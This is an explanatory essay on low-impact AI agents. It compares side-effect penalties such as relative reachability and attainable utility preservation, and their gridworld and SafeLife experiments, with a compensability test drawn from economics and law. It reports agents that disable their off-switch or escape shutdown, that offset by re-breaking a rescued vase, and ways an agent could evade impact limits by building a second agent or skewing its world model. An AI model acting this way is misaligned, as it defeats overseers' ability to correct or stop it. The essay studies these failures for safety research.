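# Compensable Harm and Low Impact in the Design of AI Agents

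## What would it mean to count a harm as small because it can be paid for?

An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf, such as a program that edits files or places orders, or a robot that moves things about a house. It can damage things that its instructions never mentioned. AI safety researchers use the term "side effects" for changes an agent causes that its task did not call for. One way to limit them is to build agents that change as little as possible beyond what the task requires. Courts, insurers and economists judge harm differently, treating a loss as less serious if money can make it good. A designer could borrow that idea, let an agent cause any harm that its owner can pay for, and call the result low impact. Whether this rule could replace a limit on change depends on what "can pay for" means and on what money can replace.

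### Side effects and the low-impact agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose designer wants it to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, everything else in the room has a value of zero, and the robot will probably knock the vase over because the straight path is faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it might harm.

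The example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation (here, where the robot, the box and the vase are). It takes an *action*, such as a step to the left. It then gets a *reward*, a number that the designer's formula assigns to that action in that state, and training favours behaviour that earns a high total. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A designer can use this action to define a baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the agent's effects. In the example, the baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. The paper also distinguishes damage that the task needs, such as breaking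 eggs to make an omelette, from side effects, such as breaking a vase that the robot could have avoided by taking a little longer to cross the room.

The entry *Low impact* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, defines a low-impact agent as a hypothetical system that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of any kind. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, enchanted brooms multiply and go on filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and disturb little else. If told to paint all cars pink, it would not use self-replicating machines that kept replicating after the last car was done.

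This approach is appealing because measuring how much has changed might be simpler than specifying which changes are bad, which depends on human values and involves many exceptions. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses the same idea. It penalizes the AI for making the world differ from one in which nobody ever switched it on, instead of spelling out ever more safety conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on such a penalty with one that adjusts as the agent runs.

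The pink cars also show where the economy gives out. People will notice the new colour, and the designer has no wish to prevent that. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the finished task, the replicating paint gets through as well. Sorting the acceptable consequences from the bad ones, as Arbital concedes, brings back the value judgements that made "avoid bad effects" so hard to specify. Counting every consequence is no better, since an agent that cured cancer would then have a reason to kill enough people to hold the death rate constant. (Cancelling an effect in order to lower the measured penalty goes by the name of offsetting.)

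Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Economists typically measure an externality by asking what it would take to fully compensate the people affected.

### The compensability test

Take the baseline to be the world in which the agent did nothing. For each person the action affects, find the smallest payment that would leave that person as well off as in the baseline. Add the payments up. If the total is no larger than a budget the designer fixed beforehand, the action counts as low impact. In symbols, let *u* be how well off person *i* is, given a state of the world and a sum of money *m*; let *s* be the state after the action, *s′* the baseline and *B* the budget. Then the payment owed to person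 *i*, and the condition for passing, are

$$c_i = \min\{\,c \ge 0 : u_i(s,\, m_i + c) \ge u_i(s',\, m_i)\,\}, \qquad \sum_i c_i \le B.$$

This rule is a reconstruction that combines a measure of loss from welfare economics with the "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent. None of these authors proposed it as a definition of low impact.

No payment can fall below zero, so one person's gain never cancels another's loss. If no sum of money would be enough to compensate someone, the payment is infinite and the action fails under any budget. Economists usually rule that case out by assuming, as DeMartino explains in *Harming Irreparably*, that a finite amount of some other good can always make up for a finite loss. Under that assumption, money can repair every harm. The test does not need the assumption, but a designer who assigns a dollar figure to every possible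 harm has in effect made it.

The payment to each person is that person's *willingness to accept*, the smallest sum for which someone would agree to bear a loss. It differs from willingness to pay, the most that someone would give to obtain a thing. Rotteveel et al., writing about health care, use willingness to pay where people stand to gain something and willingness to accept where they stand to lose it. A robot's bystanders stand to lose, so willingness to accept is the relevant measure for them. The choice greatly affects the total. A meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt, which Rotteveel et al. cite, put the overall ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay at 3.28. The gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for things without a market, so a designer who relied on willingness to pay would underestimate losses most where there are no market prices to consult.

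The budget needs to set a time period as well as an amount. A robot that breaks a $40 vase every day stays within a limit of $100 per errand but does $14,600 of damage in a year. Software can repeat a harm even more easily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares a clerk who misreads one page and makes one bad order with an agent that keeps making orders influenced by the page until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

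### Four errands

Suppose a household robot carries a box by the shortest path and has a budget of $100 per errand. On the way, it may do one of the following.

- (a) It breaks a $40 vase, and a shop next door sells the same one.
- (b) It destroys the only copy of a family's letters.
- (c) It crosses a neighbour's garden without asking and leaves no mark.
- (d) It runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of starting a $50 million fire, when its owner has $1 million.

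The vase passes easily because its owner needs $40 and a little for the trouble. The letters have no shop price, so the result depends on whether the family names $500, names $50,000 or refuses to name any sum. For the garden, the payment is zero if the neighbour cares only about the state of the lawn, and more than zero if the neighbour minds that something crossed it uninvited. For the fire, the result depends on when the loss is calculated. Beforehand, the expected loss is $500, five times the budget, even if the people at risk would ask no premium for bearing it. Afterwards, the loss is zero in 99,999 errands out of 100,000 and $50 million in the remaining one, and the owner can cover only a fiftieth of that. An agent that has to choose before it acts can use only the expected loss.

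### Possible, actual and secured payment

So far the test has asked only how large the payment would have to be. It is a further matter whether anyone pays.

In the weakest version of this idea, nobody has to pay the compensation. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks wanted to judge reforms that help some people and hurt others, without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a change is desirable if the gainers could in theory compensate the losers and still be better off (*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, agreed that compensation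 should not always be required, but noted that reform without it had left behind "a roll of victims".

The compensability test resembles the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, but it compares losses with a budget instead of with gains. It therefore measures how small a harm is, rather than whether the action is efficient. Breaking a $40 vase to save ten seconds fails the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, because ten seconds are worth less than $40 to almost anyone, but it passes the compensability test with a $100 budget. An action that costs bystanders $10,000 and earns $1 million passes the Kaldor-Hicks criterion but exceeds that budget.

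Both are open to an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, which DeMartino quotes: if the gainers could compensate the losers but do not, why is that an improvement? If a robot breaks a vase and the robot's owner could replace it but doesn't, the person who lost the vase is still worse off. Defenders of Kaldor-Hicks reply that decisions should be judged together, because a person who loses from one change gains from others and comes out ahead over a lifetime. According to DeMartino, this reply requires each harm to be small compared with the person's gains, and it requires losses to fall more or less at random. Those conditions might hold on a street where every household owns a robot, but they do not hold for a neighbour who owns none and only ever has vases broken.

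Sen's objection no longer applies if the victims are actually compensated in full. Nobody is then worse off, and if someone is better off, economists call the change a Pareto improvement. The remaining difficulties are practical. Someone has to find the victims, establish the loss and trace it to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record of the agent's decisions and actions as a precondition for any liability rule to work. The owner must also still have the money when the claim is made.

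Secured payment deals with that last problem by requiring the money before the agent acts. The nearest existing design is *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). The operator of a software agent posts a bond that covers the largest possible payout, and the bond pays for any losses that remain after repair. The scheme excludes effects in the physical world, so it would not cover even the vase. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers compulsory liability insurance and staked collateral, and *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers a risk charge on each action that has side effects. In the fire example, the owner would have to secure $50 million of cover before the errand began, or the robot would have to take a longer path.

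### The case for the test

A designer has to weigh a scratched floor against a wiped hard disk, and money provides a common unit for doing so. Physical measures of change do this badly. If impact were the distance that atoms move, raking a sandpit would count for more than erasing the disk. People can observe, measure and compare sums of money, but not happiness. However, a dollar usually means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so an agent that minimised the total payment would tend to steer its damage towards people who would settle for less.

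The test also means that the designer doesn't have to foresee every harm, such as a broken vase, because people generally know what they have lost and can report it. An impact penalty, by contrast, depends on how the designer chose to represent the world. Amodei and colleagues warn that, depending on this choice, a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. But reports can also be inaccurate or incomplete, since Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that claimants may exaggerate, and people don't report harms they never discover.

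The test gives the right answer in most of Arbital's awkward cases. Owners who like their pink cars need no payment, and killing people to steady the death rate would require enormous or infinite compensation, so the agent has nothing to gain from it. Hospitals are a harder case, because Arbital counts their lost income after a cure for cancer as an acceptable consequence, while the test as stated would charge for it. Hicks had already observed that any change in prices damages one side of the market. A workable version would have to exempt some losses of this kind, and deciding which ones requires the kind of value judgement that low impact was supposed to avoid.

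Institutions already put prices on harm, including harm from AI. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of what followed real incidents, counts 53 cases in which AI companies provided compensation. In one, a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate reports. But the people affected often had little say in whether compensation came, what form it took or who received it. A sum set this way may be far from the smallest amount they would have accepted.

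The most practical argument is that an agent allowed a limited amount of trivial damage can get on with useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) suggests how much stricter rules might reduce that work. In its experiments, AI agents could grant favours to one team at the expense of an absent team, and the researchers then penalised the harmful favours. Among favours set up as traps, the harmful share fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same margin. A penalty on all change, rather than only on harm, would presumably reduce useful work further, because it would also apply to changes that nobody minds.

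## What do formal impact measures count?

The compensability test adds up people's losses in money, while the impact measures that AI researchers have built and tested calculate how much an action changes what the agent could do afterward. Breaking a vase scores badly because the agent can no longer bring about any situation in which the vase is whole. The formula doesn't include the vase's owner or its price, so paying the owner generally doesn't change the score.

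### Subtracting a penalty from the task score

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the general form in one line:

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here *u* is the agent's score for the task (not a person's well-being, as in the compensability formula), *R* is the impact penalty, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The agent chooses whatever makes *U* largest, so it will accept more impact if its task score rises enough. If an action adds 10 to *u* and 4 to *R*, the agent will take it whenever μ is below 2.5. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted *u* to have a maximum that the agent could easily get close to, and *R* to have no maximum. An agent making paperclips would then run out of points to earn while the penalty for further expansion kept growing.

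Defining *R* is harder. Physically, every action changes everything that comes after it, if only by moving atoms about. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let *V<sub>w</sub>* be the values these quantities take in a possible world *w*, let *X* be the event that the AI comes on, and let ¬*X* be the event that it never does. Then

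$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Because the formula uses probabilities, it leaves out consequences that the AI could not have predicted. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who changes sides because of them and decides a close election. The effect is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein want the impact to count as low, since many other small things could have swung the same vote.

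### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into something a program could compute. They split the penalty into a baseline and a *deviation measure*, which is a rule for scoring how far the actual state lies from the baseline. At each step *t* the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where *r* is the task reward, *s* the actual state, *s′* the baseline, *d* the deviation measure, and β a weight that does the same job as μ. The baseline serves only as a reference for measuring change and not as a standard of good performance, a distinction that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws.

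The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if nothing else in the environment changes. Otherwise the agent has a reason to stop people and processes from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating is irreversible and takes the world away from its starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by removing the dish from the belt, a behaviour they call interference.

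The inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start, avoids this problem. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for it. But this baseline gives the agent a reason for offsetting. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. It lifts the vase off and collects its reward. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

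*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the current state. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, in the same step that earns the reward. At the next step the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it.

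This baseline would miss delayed damage if states were compared only one step ahead. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. *Inaction rollouts* fix this by simulating two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state in which the agent had not acted. The vase breaks only in the first, and that difference counts toward the penalty for the original action. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight.

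Offsetting is not always bad, however. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to close the door, whereas the inaction baseline would give it one. Lindner and colleagues propose that an agent should undo things it did on the way to the goal, such as opening the door, but leave alone the consequences of having reached the goal, such as the vase being safe. Making this distinction requires a causal model of the task, and many tasks have no single moment of completion.

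*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes a partial compromise. If the agent plans over a short window and compares the whole plan with inaction over the same window, it has a reason to undo recent changes, such as by closing a door it has just opened, but no reason to reverse what it did long ago. Naiff and Goel consider reversing old changes more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them.

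### Choosing a deviation measure

Once there is a baseline, an obvious way to measure distance from it is to ask how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *N* is the number of steps that policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps stops mattering and only the possibility of getting there counts. The unreachability measure is then

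$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s'_t).$$

Its weakness is that every irreversible change gets the maximum score of 1. An agent that has broken one vase cannot return to the baseline, so its penalty does not increase if it breaks ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability instead looks at every state the agent might want to reach, and averages how much harder each has become. If there are *n* states in all, and *y* stands for each of them in turn, the measure is

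$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; y)\big).$$

Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and therefore four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At the start, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the one where both are broken. It has lost access to two of the four states, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses access to three, and the penalty is 3/4.

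The measure ranks two broken vases above one, but each additional vase adds less. Each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so in a room of a hundred vases the first adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4 and the tenth adds less than 1/1,000. A shopkeeper who lost a hundred identical vases would count each one as an equal loss.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues begin from the way designers actually work: they write a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward when it goes wrong. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected goal will be, so the agent should keep its ability to pursue many different goals, in the hope that this preserves its ability to pursue the right one. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which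 can be random. For each goal *i*, let *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could collect under that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|, \qquad \mathrm{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

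$$\text{net reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\mathrm{Penalty}}{\mathrm{Scale}}.$$

Suppose that by doing nothing, the agent could collect 10 points for one auxiliary goal and 5 for another. An action lowers the 10 to 7 and raises the 5 to 6. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10 + 5 = 15, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.18 points of reward. Dividing by the scale is necessary because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. If the designer doubled all the auxiliary rewards, the penalty and the scale would both double, and the agent would lose the same amount.

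Scaling also makes λ = 1 a threshold in the experiments below. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no reward for any auxiliary goal afterward. The penalty then equals the scale, which makes the agent's net reward for finishing 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

### Why AUP also counts gains

In the two-goal example, relative reachability's rule for summing differences would have counted only the loss of 3. That seems more sensible, since an agent that becomes better at pursuing the right goal has done no harm. Turner and colleagues also count gains so that their measure penalizes an agent for avoiding shutdown. A switched-off agent cannot pursue any goal. If an agent that is about to be switched off escapes, say by hiding in the factory, it becomes better able to pursue almost every goal than if it had done nothing. A measure that counts only losses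 gives this escape a penalty of zero, even though escaping prevents the designers from making their correction.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in an off-switch test using the inaction baseline. The agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only decreases, and left it alone when they counted changes in both directions. But they warn that counting increases can hinder improvements people want. Either measure can use either rule, so the choice of which changes to count is separate from the choice between states and goals.

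Counting gains is also easier to evade than counting losses. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong that an agent can evade a limit on the growth of its own power by building a second agent. The formula scores only what the first agent can do, so it does not limit the second agent's power. A limit on losses does not have this loophole, but it does not stop the first agent from acquiring power. A powerful enough agent could make drastic changes without losing any of its own options.

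### The gridworld experiments

The early tests used gridworlds, small rooms made of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in three of them. Two of these, Sushi and Vase, are the conveyor-belt examples. In the third, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down, which is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner, or push it right, which takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The agent earned 50 points for completing the task. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, recorded whether it had behaved as the designer wanted, with 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for unsafe behaviour. Each result is an average of 20 runs with different random seeds.

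| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | ignores magnitude (Box) | ignores magnitude (Box); offsets if discounted (Vase) | ignores magnitude (Box) |
| Relative reachability | interferes (Sushi) | offsets, unless undiscounted and counting only decreases (Vase) | passes all three |
| Attainable utility | interferes (Sushi) | offsets, at least some of the time (Vase) | passes all three |

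Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, since neither task gives an agent a reason to do damage. The penalties caused the failures in those two tasks. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 in Sushi, and its discounted version with the inaction baseline scored 0 in Vase. Box was the only one of the three tasks in which an agent with no penalty did the damage, and it scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score to nearly 1 under every baseline, while unreachability left it at 0. Moving the box in either direction is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so unreachability gives both directions the maximum penalty.

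For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these rooms, but a designer outside the laboratory would have to find one without such a score.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a different side effect for the agent to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, though the 2-point penalty was hidden from it. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions that assigned each state a number between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67. An AUP agent that could simulate nine steps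 ahead with a perfect model of the room got the best result in all five gridworlds. Changing one design choice at a time made it fail in the predicted gridworld. It put the vase back on the belt with the inaction baseline, blocked the pallet with the starting-state baseline, and disabled the off-switch when it counted only decreases in attainable reward.

Relative reachability failed two of these five tests, the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues ran it with the inaction baseline and counted only decreases, and they expect it would pass all five with the baseline and treatment of gains they chose for their own method. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which baseline to use and whether to count gains than about whether to count states or goals.

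A "model-free" version of AUP, which learns by trial and error and cannot simulate the future, also failed the off-switch test because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. For example, a single auxiliary goal might give 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing, and being off is worth 0 points. Rollouts correct this by assuming that the agent keeps doing nothing, so they compare disabling the switch with actual shutdown.

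Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough. If the abilities to achieve different goals were mostly unrelated, they argue, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Damage that interferes with one goal probably interferes with many. But each room had only dozens of states and one possible side effect, and a crate stuck in a corner affects a large share of what can happen in such a room.

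### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a harder test, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread across the grid. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, while its side-effect score measured how much it had disturbed green patterns that the task reward did not count. Disturbing one such pattern adds roughly 4 to the score.

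Random goals over raw screens would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and rewarded the auxiliary goal according to that number. It had no intended meaning. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without any penalty:

- In a simple building task, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects.
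- In a building task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.
- In a building task with more green cells to avoid, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward.
- In a task that consisted of removing red cells, it cut side effects by only a quarter.

With a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the last two of these tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

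AUP had therefore moved beyond toy rooms, with mixed results. The agents also faced the same environments in testing as in training. In separate runs on the simple building task, Turner and colleagues varied the final weight on the penalty:

| Final penalty weight λ | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
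| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A small weight on the impact penalty halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward. Nearly eliminating them reduced the reward by nine-tenths, and at the highest weight the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one worsened the results, and the reward fell to 0.2. The researchers had expected the opposite based on the gridworlds and could not explain the result.

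### Setting the weight

A designer could start with a weight μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. The SafeLife figures suggest that this might work, since reward and damage both rose gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against relying on it, because the designer might lower μ a million times without seeing any action, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and make the agent dangerous. There might even be no safe range, because news that a powerful AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

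These experiments are six to eight years old, and much of the later work has used their components in other designs. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) recasts the problem as a game in which a human tells the AI its true objective only after a delay, so the AI does best by staying ready for a range of objectives. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only effects that count as negative.

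*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot see the whole state, by comparing what the agent expects to be achievable before and after it acts. It also weights the penalty so much more heavily than the task reward that no gain on the task can outweigh an avoidable impact.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from 2026, keeps the trade but lets the exchange rate move. It lists three shortcomings of AUP: the need to compute what is achievable under each auxiliary goal, the lack of a principled way to choose λ, and the absence of any guarantee about how often the agent does harm. The paper's method replaces the auxiliary goals with any set of scoring functions *q<sub>i</sub>* and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a safe default action *a*<sub>0</sub>:

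$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. It raises λ if the loss exceeds the target rate α, and otherwise lowers λ or leaves it alone. The step size η controls how much λ changes. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps offset one step with a loss of 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the average loss settles at or below the target however the environment behaves.

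The paper compares this moving weight with a fixed λ in a gridworld where eight species multiply in summer and thin out in winter. Moving onto an occupied square counts as harm. Both agents did harm on nearly the same share of steps, 22.5% with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the moving one, but the moving-weight agent earned 70 points and the fixed-weight agent 62. In a 70-step winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps at a time and visited 19 squares, while the moving-weight agent visited 36. The moving-weight agent also did more harm in that run, 55 units compared with 19.

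The guarantee concerns how often losses occur on average, which the paper acknowledges is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Unlike AUP, the method also needs someone to define and observe the loss. In the gridworld, the designers declared that disturbing a species was harm. A household robot would need a comparable signal for the letters it destroyed.

### Admitted weaknesses

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. A room with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs, and SafeLife has billions of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample. AUP scales better because it learns only one value function per auxiliary goal, but in SafeLife, learning the function for a single goal still took one million of the five million training steps.

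All these measures also depend on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could lower its penalty by adopting a model of the world in which its actions appear to change little. They found almost no research on this problem for impact measures.

Doing nothing is a poor default wherever stopping is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee spills, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving safely. Following the road would be a better default, but then someone has to define a default for each task. Lindner and colleagues use jumping to illustrate a related flaw in rollouts. The simulation has the agent leave the ground and then do nothing, so the agent cannot plan its landing. The 2026 calibration method explicitly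 assumes that the default action causes no loss.

Relative reachability still gives every state the same weight, although people care much more about some than others. A state in which the family's letters exist counts the same as one in which a chair stands slightly to the left. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing λ does not help, because the penalty depends only on mass. AUP can reflect such differences, but only if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that represent what people value.

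Even with good weights, the options being counted are the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of AUP and of a related method based on future tasks. If the robot has no use for the neighbour's garden under any of its auxiliary goals, it receives no penalty for ruining the garden.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight for each state and learning the weights from human feedback. Naiff and Goel think this may be easier than teaching an agent human values in full, because people who disagree about whether a change is good can still agree that it is big. For example, they say Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

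## When does the law treat money as enough?

Courts have decided for centuries whether to stop a harm or to let it happen and make someone pay. The compensability test treats a loss as small if an affordable payment can make up for it, but courts often accept money for other reasons, such as the expense of stopping the harm or the difficulty of bargaining beforehand. A designer who borrows from the law therefore has to look at why a court accepted payment as well as whether it did.

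### What a court can order

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) defines a remedy as anything a court can do for someone who has suffered a harm or faces one. One aim is to restore the plaintiff to the "rightful position", the position the plaintiff would have been in without the wrong. The compensability test has almost the same aim, but its baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, while a court's is a world in which the defendant did nothing wrong. If a carefully driven robot would also have woken the neighbour's baby, the court leaves the lost sleep out of the award.

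Suppose a delivery company's robots cut across a farmer's field without permission. They flatten $300 worth of crops and save the company $2,000. A court could use several remedies:

- Damages are money for the plaintiff's loss. The company would pay the farmer $300.
- An injunction is an order to stop doing something or, less often, to do something. The company would have to keep its robots off the field, and the court could punish it for disobeying.
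- Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract. If the company had agreed to sell the farmer a strip of land, the court could make it hand over the land instead of paying for the broken promise.
- Disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. The company would pay $2,000, which is $1,700 more than the farmer lost.
- Punitive damages are a further sum meant to punish and deter, and some scholars would also use them to charge for risks too large to insure.

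Only ordinary damages correspond to the compensability test. Disgorgement depends on the company's gain, and punitive damages depend partly on how badly it behaved. A court can grant an injunction without putting a price on the field.

### Three ways to protect an entitlement

A court has to decide who is in the right before it chooses a remedy. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) calls this assigning the "entitlement". If one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence, the law has to favour one of them.

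The compensability test has no such step, so it counts the income that hospitals lose when someone cures cancer as compensable harm. A court would not, because no hospital is entitled to have its patients stay ill.

Calabresi and Melamed then distinguish three kinds of protection. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have demanded more. Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not transfer the entitlement, even to a willing buyer.

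The same asset can fall under all three rules. In the article's example, Taney owns a house. If his neighbour Marshall wants it, a property rule applies, and Marshall has to offer enough to persuade him to sell. If the government wants the land for a public purpose, a liability rule applies, and the government can take the house by paying a sum that officials consider fair. If Taney is drunk, an inalienability rule applies, and he cannot validly sell the house to anyone. The rule depends on who is taking the object and in what circumstances, as well as on the object itself, so a designer couldn't just sort a robot's surroundings into objects it may pay for and objects it may not touch.

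#### The cost of bargaining

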